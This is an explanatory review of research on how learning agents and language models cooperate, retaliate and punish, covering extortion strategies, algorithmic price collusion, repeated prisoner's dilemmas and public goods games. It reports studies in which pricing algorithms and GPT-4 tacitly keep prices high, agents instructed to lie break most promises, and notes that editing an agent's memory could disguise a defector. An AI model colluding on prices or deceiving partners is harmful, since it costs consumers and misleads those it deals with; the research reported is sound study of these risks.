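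With the usual payoffs, one strategy for extorting a larger share of the gains cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner exploits it, 7/26 after it exploits its partner, and 0 after mutual defection. A partner that responds only to its own payoff does best by cooperating every time. It then averages 1.91 points a round, compared with 1 for mutual defection, while the extortioner averages 3.73.

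In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained against naive learners discovered strategies very close to this type of extortion. Two fixed extortioners of this kind would eventually get stuck in mutual defection, because neither ever cooperates after both have defected. But agents that are still learning can respond to each other's demands.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process in agents that adapt during a single game without any change to their networks, much as language models adapt to a conversation. The Google agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They were not told which opponent they faced, so they had to infer its strategy from its moves.

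With this mixture of opponents, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect if they trained only with another learner, or if the researchers told them at the start of each game whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues then tested the steps separately. An agent that trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify an opponent within a game and switch to the reply with the highest payoff. The researchers froze this agent's network and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, which gave in because cooperating on bad terms still earned a higher payoff than refusing. People who faced an extortioner in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues were less compliant.

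Finally, two agents that had learned to extort played against each other and kept learning. Each made it profitable for the other to cooperate a little more. Cooperation increased during individual games, and further training reinforced it.

This is encouraging for developers who expect many different agents to meet, since exposure to varied opponents was enough to start the process. But the two learners were evenly matched. When only one could adjust its long-term strategy, they cooperated on unfair terms, and a similar imbalance could arise between a new model and an older one. The experiments also used small networks and only the prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues approximated an endless game with a fixed 100 rounds, and a more capable learner might work out which round is the last and defect in it.

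### Learning to punish rule-breakers

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied groups of eight agents that had to learn to punish as a separate skill. The agents saw only the pixels around them and at first moved at random. They had to find and eat berries, which were worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating one, an agent got only 1 point for each berry it ate.

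Any agent could fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some conditions, eating a pink berry broke a rule and changed the colour the other agents saw the eater as. An agent that hit a marked rule-breaker gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The designers therefore supplied both the rule and a reward for enforcing it, which removed the usual temptation to leave punishment to others. Hitting a marked agent still lowered the group's total by 20 points, and hitting an unmarked one lowered it by 55.

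Without the rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because they had eaten many other berries by the time it took effect. With the rule, they first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to leave pink berries alone. Groups with the rule scored more points than groups without one, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment.

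Köster and colleagues then added what they call a silly rule, which also forbade a harmless berry. Agents now had more rule-breakers to practise punishing, so they became good at it sooner, which in turn taught others to avoid the poison sooner. The researchers divided training into ten stages. In stages four to six, groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than groups with only the useful rule, although the difference in stage six is no longer significant after a correction for making ten comparisons.

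The researchers also placed single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents from groups with the silly rule went after the marked agent more quickly and were more reluctant to eat the poison. So the extra practice had changed what individual agents learned as well as how the groups behaved.

The experiment is better evidence about learning to enforce rules than about deterring defectors. Eating a pink berry harms only the eater, so no agent gains at another's expense by breaking the rule. The punishers enforced the ban on the harmless berry in the same way as the ban on poison, which fits Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can sustain almost any rule. The silly rule helped because it came alongside a useful one and obeying it did little harm. A more harmful rule would have given the agents the same practice at enforcing rules.

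### Pricing algorithms that punish discounts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned by trial and error to keep prices high through the threat of a price war. Nobody instructed them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Each period, the firms simultaneously choose from 15 prices. If each firm maximises its own profit for that period alone, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

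Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for every combination of last period's two prices and its own next price, a total of 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, it moves the relevant entry part of the way (15% in the main experiment) towards the profit just earned plus 0.95 times the highest estimate for the next period. At first it chooses prices at random to gather information. In the main experiment, the share of random choices fell to about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

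Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the average profit gain:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per firm once the algorithms' behavior has stabilized, πᴺ is the profit under competition and πᴹ is the profit under monopoly. The gain is 0% under full competition and 100% when the firms do as well as a monopolist. In this market, πᴺ is about 0.223 per period and πᴹ about 0.337. In the main experiment, the algorithms averaged a gain of 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 each. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90% as the researchers varied how fast the algorithms learned and how much they experimented.

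High prices alone don't show that the algorithms are retaliating. They might instead have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To find out, Calvano and colleagues waited until the strategies had settled, forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, and then let it return to its learned strategy. The price both algorithms most often settled on was 1.78.

| Algorithm | Before the cut | Forced cut | Next period | About 5–7 periods later |
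|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cut: forced algorithm | 1.78 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.78 |
| Large cut: other algorithm | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.55 | 1.78 |
| Small cut: forced algorithm | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.78 |
| Small cut: other algorithm | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.55 | 1.78 |

*Approximate averages, calculated from the percentage changes that Calvano and colleagues report. In most cases, prices had returned to their old level by the last column.*

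The other algorithm answered with a price war, cutting its price by about 13% whether the original cut was large or small. After the small cut, to 1.74, both algorithms dropped their prices well below that level, whereas prices returning to their usual level would have risen. The algorithm that had been forced to make the original cut also lowered its price further, as if it expected retaliation. On average, a price cut reduced the cheating algorithm's discounted profits by 3–4%, and cheating was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

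The punishment was milder than it could have been, since prices stayed above the competitive level. It was also always temporary, and Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger. While experimenting, one of the algorithms would sooner or later have cut its price by chance, which under grim trigger would have started a permanent price war. Random experimentation seems to have selected for forgiveness, much as accidental defections do in the simulated tournaments and populations.

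The algorithms priced almost competitively when they lacked the means or the motive to retaliate. Their profit gains were small when they couldn't remember last period's prices, and fell to 16% when they valued the next period at only 0.35 of the present one. The 16% figure overstates the collusion, because rounding to the nearest available price could by itself produce a gain of up to 12%.

Retaliation succeeds here by our four measures. The firms cooperate at a high rate, they recover quickly from a defection, and the price war hurts them little. But at a price of 1.78, customers pay about 21% more than under competition, and about 83% of potential customers buy something instead of 94%. By the standard formula for this kind of demand, customers lose about 0.27 per potential customer in each period. The two firms together gain only 0.20, so the arrangement causes a net loss.

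Adding competitors weakened collusion. The average profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, although punishments became harsher and longer. A firm that entered and left the market at random weakened collusion more. The profit gain then dropped below 60%, punishments became mild, and price cuts were often profitable.

Slow learning is a more serious limit on what the experiment implies for real markets. With typical settings, the algorithms took about 850,000 periods to settle, or more than eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Firms could train their algorithms in simulation first, but much of what an algorithm learned applied only to its original rival. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to not quite its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

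### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of two competing firms in almost the same market, for only 300 periods. In each period, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices and its notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was also a language model.

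Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to explore aggressive options and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. With the first, profits came close to a monopolist's, and prices sometimes exceeded what a monopolist would set. A firm could therefore end up colluding because of innocently worded instructions. The August 2026 version of the paper adds that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

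The models may have avoided discounts to prevent price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in their notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs, erased the model's notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was higher by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount, so erasing the notes can't explain both effects.

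The evidence that the models retaliated is weaker. With the profitability instructions, a competitor's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the model's next price, and some of that cut carried over into later periods. With the other instructions, the response was about a fifth of a cent. By comparison, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms responded to a 4-cent cut with one of about 23 cents. The small price changes that Fish and colleagues found could be punishment, but a seller that simply follows the market would also make them.

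So the models may have kept prices high because they predicted that discounts would start a price war, even though price wars were rare. If so, the threat came partly from the models' own notes. The models may have learned that discounts provoke retaliation from business and economics texts in their training data, although Fish and colleagues say the source of this tendency is unknown.

### High prices without threats

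Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using "collusion" only for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition may be too narrow. They prove that prices can stay well above the competitive level even if neither seller's algorithm explicitly encodes a threat and each seller tries to maximise its own revenue.

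In their model, one seller adopts a no-regret learning algorithm, which in the long run earns at least about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The other seller then chooses any pricing policy that earns it at least what random prices would. Prices end up high even if the second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and so cannot respond to the first seller.

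Suppose, for example, that a customer will pay up to 10 and buys from the cheaper of two sellers, who have no costs. If one seller picks its price at random between 0 and 10, the other makes the sale at price *p* with probability 1 − *p*/10. Its expected revenue is *p*(1 − *p*/10), which is highest at a price of 5. A learning algorithm would therefore settle on 5, and the customer would pay an average of 3.75 even though neither seller ever punishes the other. Under ordinary price competition, the sellers would undercut each other until the price was close to 0.

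The second seller could do better for a while by always charging slightly under 5, but the learner would eventually lower its own price in response to losing every sale. One could call that prospect an implicit threat, since it gives the second seller a reason not to undercut. But any seller that adjusts to the market would do the same, and a rule against retaliation could hardly forbid that. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that two strategies without explicit threats can form a Nash equilibrium with prices close to the monopoly level, so these high prices needn't be a mistake by either side.

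The results don't contradict those of Calvano and colleagues, because the algorithms are different. Q-learning algorithms that couldn't remember past prices kept their prices close to the competitive level, and those that could remember them developed a visible punishment. A forced price cut can help distinguish the two mechanisms if the researchers first stop all learning. An algorithm that has learned to retaliate will still start a price war, whereas one that draws its prices from a fixed distribution will keep pricing as before. Regulators could run this test on real pricing software if they could obtain the code, but software that didn't retaliate might still be overcharging customers.

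## Language models in repeated games: memory, retaliation and forgiveness

The language models in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment seldom faced a real price war, so the experiment revealed little about how a model treats a partner that has cheated it. The prisoner's dilemma suits this question better because every defection is easy to see. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Akata and colleagues had language models play repeated two-player games and found that GPT-4 stayed unforgiving after a single defection, much like a Grudger. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the games were short. *The Memory Curse* reports that games in early studies of this kind typically lasted ten rounds at most. Later experiments with more models and much longer games show that some models forgive far more readily than others.

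### Forgiveness in tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against standard programs such as tit for tat and the Grudger. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each move, a model received the rules, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after that round. It then wrote a short explanation and chose its move. Each tournament had five phases, and higher-scoring strategies got more copies in the next phase.

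| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation probability 0.9 | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| Continuation probability 0.75 | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| 0.9, with a new random player in every phase | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
| 0.9, mostly language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

*How often each model cooperated in the round after it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. Claude played only in the last tournament.*

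Gemini nearly always retaliated, while Claude usually forgave. How often a model forgave also depended on the other players. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often in the last tournament as in the first, although the chance of another round was the same in both. All three language models cooperated in more than 90% of rounds in the last tournament, so a defection there probably came more often after a period of mutual cooperation.

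Claude's forgiveness left it open to exploitation. A player who defects once against one of these models and then cooperates for the rest of the match gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in every round in which the model retaliates. How long the retaliation lasts depends on how often the model resumes cooperating after a round in which it alone defected. In the last tournament, Claude did so 65% of the time, GPT-4o mini 32% and Gemini 16%. If we treat these rates as fixed probabilities, the expected loss is about 1.5 points against Claude, 3.6 against GPT-4o mini and 10 against Gemini, so the 2-point gain would make an occasional defection profitable only against Claude.

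Even so, Claude finished ahead of GPT-4o mini. The three models, a random player and a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy each started the tournament with four copies. The tournament ended with six copies each of Gemini and the inferring program, five of Claude and three of GPT-4o mini. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could easily be due to chance.

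In another tournament, the continuation probability was only 0.25, well below the 1/2 at which a Grudger's threat of retaliation starts to deter defection. Gemini cooperated in 2% of rounds and grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out. Retaliation was too unlikely to explain GPT-4o mini's cooperation, which seems to have been habitual.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two language models classify a sample of the written explanations. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time if their explanation discussed the opponent's likely strategy, and never if it didn't, though the second figure is based on only about 23 decisions. The corresponding figures for Google's models were 97% and 85%. It is unclear whether the models retaliated because they had considered the opponent's strategy, or discussed it because they were about to retaliate.

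### What a longer record does to cooperation

Preventing a model from writing out its reasoning is one way to investigate this. In *The Memory Curse*, which appeared in May 2026, Liu and colleagues did so as part of a larger study of how models behave when they can see more of the past. They tested seven openly available models in four games, always with copies of the same model playing each other, for up to 500 rounds:

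- **Prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0 in place of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- **Public goods game:** Three players each kept or contributed 1 point. Contributions grew by half, and the players shared them equally. Everyone got 1.5 points if all contributed and 1 point if nobody did.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two players each claimed 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims matched, both received that amount. Otherwise both received the lower claim, adjusted by a bonus of 2 for the lower claimant and a penalty of 2 for the higher one. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.
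- **Trust game:** Two cooperators got 10 points each and two defectors got 4 each. One player could get 20 by defecting alone, which left the other with nothing. The other player could get only 6 by defecting alone.

Liu and colleagues told the models to maximise their long-run payoff and that the chance of another round was 99%. By the folk theorem, the threat of retaliation could easily sustain cooperation in such a long game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move. The researchers varied the history length from 0 to 80 rounds and ran each setting three times.

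| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
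| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

*Percentage of moves that were cooperative when models saw 2 past rounds → 80 past rounds.*

Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined as the models could see more past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, though a few declines were small. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 90% or more whenever the models could see at least two past rounds.

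Some memory was essential for cooperation. Without any history, no model cooperated more than 15% of the time in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single visible round raised every model's cooperation to at least 99%. But histories much shorter than 80 rounds could also reduce cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the same game fell from 85% with three visible rounds to 36% with five.

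Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation collapsed in the other three games.

Liu and colleagues suggest that cooperation starts to break down after an occasional stray defection. If a model is given only the last two rounds, the defection drops out of its record after two rounds, but with a memory of 80 rounds it stays for 80, along with every act of retaliation that followed, until the record consists mostly of defections. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate that a player with a longer memory can react less strongly to each defection and still deter cheating, but the models that stopped cooperating do not seem to have made that adjustment. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, people also cooperated most with limited memory.

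If early accidents matter this much, repeated runs of the same setting should end very differently, and some did. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated an average of 34% of the time, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. One run of full cooperation and two of almost none would produce those figures. With only three runs per setting, many of the percentages are rough estimates, but the decline across models and games is too consistent to be due to chance.

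### Testing the explanation

Liu and colleagues first searched the models' written reasoning and counted defensive or hostile words, such as "betray", "risk" and "retaliate", and cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual". As GPT-OSS-20B's history length rose from 2 to 80, its use of cooperative words fell from 36 to 15 per thousand, and its use of defensive words fell from 14 to 13. The other four models in this comparison also used fewer cooperative words, and their use of defensive words hardly changed.

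These counts suggest that the models did not become more vindictive when they were given more of the game's history, but counting words is a crude method. It treats "mutual" as cooperative even in "mutual defection", and it treats "tit for tat" as cooperative although it is a way of retaliating. Two agents that keep defecting against each other also have less cooperation to write about, so the change in vocabulary could be a result of the collapse in cooperation rather than its cause.

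In one public goods game with 20 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B decided in its reasoning to contribute only after both other players had contributed. The other players were copies of the same model, and if all three adopted this rule, none would ever contribute first. In a trust game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B justified defecting by citing its partner's "unwavering behavior", but Gemma had been defecting too, so each agent may have been waiting for the other to change.

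**Mixing long and short memories.** If long memory reduces cooperation, an agent that sees 80 rounds should cooperate less than a partner that sees 2. Liu and colleagues tested this with five models in the trust game. With all five, the long-memory agent cooperated less than its partner, by between 10 and 28 percentage points. With four of them, the short-memory agent also cooperated less than it did when paired with another short-memory agent, so one agent's memory affected both. But the short-memory agent was always player 1, and the trust game gives its two players different payoffs, so some of the gap may come from the players' roles, which the study could have checked by swapping them.

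The results in the three-player public goods game were less uniform. Replacing one short-memory agent with a long-memory one reduced GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 47% to 28%. With Llama-4-Scout, however, groups with one or two long-memory agents cooperated about 90% of the time, compared with 83% when all three had short memories and 46% when all three had long ones. Perhaps a single short-memory agent can restart cooperation that would otherwise have stalled, although the 46% figure varied widely between runs.

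A longer history also means a longer prompt, which might confuse a model whatever the history contains. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues always showed the models 80 rounds of the trust game but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated.

| Model | All 80 rounds real | Last 40 real | Last 10 real | Last 2 real | Only 2 rounds shown |
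|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 11 | 46 | 84 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 13 | 26 | 36 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 32 | 66 | 97 | 51 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2 | 12 | 71 | 88 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 29 | 33 | 45 | 38 |

*Percentage of moves that were cooperative. In the last column, the models saw two real rounds and no invented ones.*

This is the strongest evidence in the paper. Cooperation rose sharply in most models even though the prompt covered as many rounds as before, so length alone can't explain the collapse. The last column also shows that all five models cooperated more with 78 invented friendly rounds and 2 real ones than with the 2 real rounds alone. A long memory can therefore help cooperation if the remembered rounds are friendly.

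Liu and colleagues also tried invented histories that included mutual defection, this time in the traveler's dilemma. With two real rounds and 78 cooperative invented ones, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time. When both players made the lowest claim in some of the invented rounds, it cooperated 3% of the time. The two Llama models cooperated in almost every round with either history.

The models next had to choose moves without writing out their reasoning. At a history length of 80, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, lowered it in four and made no difference in seven. The largest change was for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, where it cooperated in 7% of its moves with written reasoning and 100% without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that models use written reasoning to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

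Reasoning is only part of the cause, because even without it, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% with two visible rounds to 25% with 80. Gemma-3-12B, also without reasoning, claimed the maximum (the cooperative choice) almost every time in the traveler's dilemma at most history lengths, but it never contributed in the public goods game at eight of the nine history lengths. This looks more like a fixed habit in each game than a decision to forgive. A model that cooperates out of habit does well with a copy of itself, but a defector could exploit it indefinitely.

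Liu and colleagues collected 1,843 pieces of reasoning from public goods games in which models had discussed future payoffs, encouraging others or preserving cooperation. They then trained Mistral-7B further on nearly all of them. At a history length of 80, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in the public goods game. It also rose in the three games the training had not covered: from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

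Liu and colleagues selected training examples for forward-looking reasoning, regardless of the move that followed, but 98% of the selected examples ended in a contribution. Mistral may therefore have learned to look ahead, or only that the right answer is to cooperate. Training a second copy on cooperative examples without forward-looking reasoning would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. The trained model also played only against itself, so the results don't show whether it would still retaliate against a partner that always defects. If it would not, the training has removed a deterrent to defection as well as the feuding.

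### A grudge or a loss of foresight?

Several of these models seem to hold grudges, by the definition used here. They defect when they are shown a long list of defections and cooperate when that list is replaced. This behavior doesn't require a desire for revenge. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to a partner who is about to defect, and 80 rounds of defection are good evidence that the partner will defect again.

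Such a model does not account for the possibility that its partner will respond to a change. In the prisoner's dilemma that GPT-OSS-20B played, a player who cooperates alone for one round gets 0 points instead of 100. If this restores cooperation, the player gets 100 more points in each later round, and with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, there will be 99 more rounds on average. Cooperating alone is therefore worthwhile if it has slightly more than a 1% chance of restoring cooperation. A model that refuses must either assign almost no chance to its partner cooperating again or ignore most of the future rounds. The results of the training experiment and the decline in cooperative language both fit the second explanation.

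A third possibility is that the models are copying their own earlier moves. The invented histories replaced both players' moves, so they removed the model's own defections as well as its partner's. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, again with each model playing against a copy of itself. A model's own last move generally influenced its next move more than its partner's last move did. If the same is true of the models in *The Memory Curse*, part of what looks like a grudge could be the model repeating its own earlier defections.

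Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Deleting the partner's old defections from the history should end a grudge but might do little about inertia. An experimenter could distinguish the two by rewriting only one player's past moves at a time. Another useful test would pair a long-memory model with a program that defects for a while and then cooperates steadily, because a copy of the model may never change its behaviour for long enough to give the model something to respond to.

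### Mistakes, messages and apologies

When two agents never defect, there is nothing to forgive, and their results don't show how either would respond if its partner did defect. In *The Memory Curse*, five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma at history lengths of two or more. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen cooperated in all 100 rounds and earned 300 points, compared with an average of 212 for people in an earlier experiment.

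Adding mistakes can reveal this. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with 10% of their moves reversed at random. Gemma-3-12B is one of the five models that had a perfect record in the games with fewer random mistakes. When the agents couldn't communicate, the rules that best matched their play included harsh versions of tit for tat, such as one that answers each defection with two. After both had defected, an agent chose to cooperate in the next round only 9% of the time. If the two decided independently, both would choose to cooperate in the same round less than 1% of the time.

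In one silent game, an agent defected in round six to see how its partner would react. The two then retaliated out of step, each returning to cooperation just as the other defected. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. The prompts and payoffs differed from those in *The Memory Curse*, so noise may not explain the whole contrast. But a model with a perfect record in a game without mistakes may still fail to recover when a mistake occurs.

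When the agents could exchange messages, the chance that an agent would return to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. In one game, after both agents had defected for two rounds, they agreed by message to cooperate again and mostly did. An agent can also use a message to explain that a defection was an accident, which its moves alone can't show.

Agents can also lie in their messages. Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed some agents to deceive their partners, and these agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Agents without that instruction broke about 1%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the deception largely backfired because partners retaliated by no longer cooperating with the liars. The researchers also used the scores to calculate which types of agent would spread in an evolving population, and the deceptive agents died out when messages were possible.

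*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) ran a shorter test on four much newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The experimenters gave two copies of the same model a made-up result from a prisoner's dilemma round. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and then chose its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also offer to take on some of the other's penalty as compensation. For example, if one agent had defected alone, it had a penalty of 0 and its partner had 10, so an offer of 5 would leave them with 5 each.

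The models' apologies were a poor guide to what they did next. Claude apologised even after both agents had cooperated. Mistral apologised after its partner had taken advantage of it, but then went on defecting, even when its partner cooperated. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, attaching a penalty to apologies helps to separate honest players from fakers. Among these language models, when one agent had defected alone, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini, but not between copies of Claude or Mistral.

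Ufeoshi and colleagues tested only a single decision after an invented event, so their results can't show whether a model would hold a grudge for 50 rounds or break its promise a few rounds later. The compensation also had no effect on any later payoff, which may have made it easy to offer.

Small changes to the set-up can matter as much as the choice of model. Han and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma in five languages and multiplied every payoff by the same number, which leaves the game's incentives unchanged. Cooperation shifted substantially with the size of the payoffs, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt described them as selfish than as cooperative. A forgiveness rate from one tournament therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and payoff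 table, and the same model may forgive more or less often when it negotiates a contract.

In the experiments on memory, the researchers also chose which past moves the model could see and presented them as a list. An agent with a persistent memory may write its own notes and choose which to consult later. A note that a partner can't be trusted could sustain a grudge long after the agent has discarded the moves that led to it. Agents' own notes did affect their behaviour in the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues. Liu and colleagues propose selective forgetting and better summaries as subjects for future work. Their experiments with rewritten histories suggest that these methods could restore cooperation, but also that anyone able to edit an agent's memory could make a defector appear to have a long record of cooperation.

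## Groups of language models that can punish free riders

Several researchers have let groups of language models pay to reduce a chosen agent's earnings, as people can in public goods experiments. So far this option has helped few models cooperate, and some models have used it against the agents that contributed most.

### Punishment across generations of agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran the first test of this kind with successive generations of models. Twelve copies of one model each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets 2 units for each unit the donor gives up. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice, so they can't retaliate directly. But a donor sees what share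 of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the agent that received that gift had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies, and join the survivors for the next generation. The new agents inherit advice about how to treat ungenerous partners, but no record of who those partners were.

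Each agent would finish with 10 units if nobody ever gave anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gave everything. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous in three of five runs, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o did not reliably improve. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

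Claude's agents learned to punish by giving less. Under one strategy from the tenth generation, a donor would give about 69% of its resources if every agent in the chain it could see had given 50%, but only about 33% if the recipient itself had given 10%. The strategy always gave at least 25%, so it was far milder than a Grudger.

In a second version of the game, donors could also spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. On average, Claude's groups finished richer with this option than without it, GPT-4o's finished about as rich, and Gemini's finished much poorer.

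Punishment itself can hardly explain the improvement in Claude's groups, because Claude punished others in only 0.06% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o and 14.29% for Gemini. Five runs of ten generations contain 7,200 encounters, so 0.06% is about four punishments. The threat of punishment may have mattered more, since every agent's instructions included a warning that others might punish it. The improvement may instead be due to chance. Three of the five runs had already succeeded without the option to punish, so adding it could have raised the number of successes by at most two.

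Gemini's losses are easier to explain. A donor that spends 1 unit on punishment destroys 2 of the recipient's, so the group loses 3. Because resources grow as agents pass them on, an early loss also removes the growth those units would have produced. Gemini's groups could therefore have ended up much poorer even if their members had been just as generous as before.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

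In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model choose, in each of 15 rounds, between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group whose members couldn't. Each group then played its own public goods game, with 20 tokens per member and contributions multiplied by 1.6. Every agent also had 20 spare tokens. In the group with sanctions, a member could use a spare token to give another member one token or take three away.

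An agent gets 40 tokens a round if nobody contributes and 52 if everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes. The instructions didn't tell the models what to aim for.

| Model | Pattern over time | Average contribution | Rounds in group with sanctions | Free riding | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Increasingly cooperative | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Increasingly cooperative | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
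| DeepSeek-V3 | Increasingly cooperative | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Increasingly cooperative | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | Unstable | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini (medium) | No change | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini (low) | No change | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Increasingly defecting | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

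*Free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The levels in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons. o3-mini (high) and o1-preview had one run each and the others five.*

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. None of them became more cooperative over time, while all four of the others did. But free riding was common in only three of the five. At its two lower settings, o3-mini mostly kept contributing about half of its tokens whatever happened. The model o1-mini usually avoided the group with sanctions, and its responses then included the argument that without sanctions it could earn more by contributing nothing.

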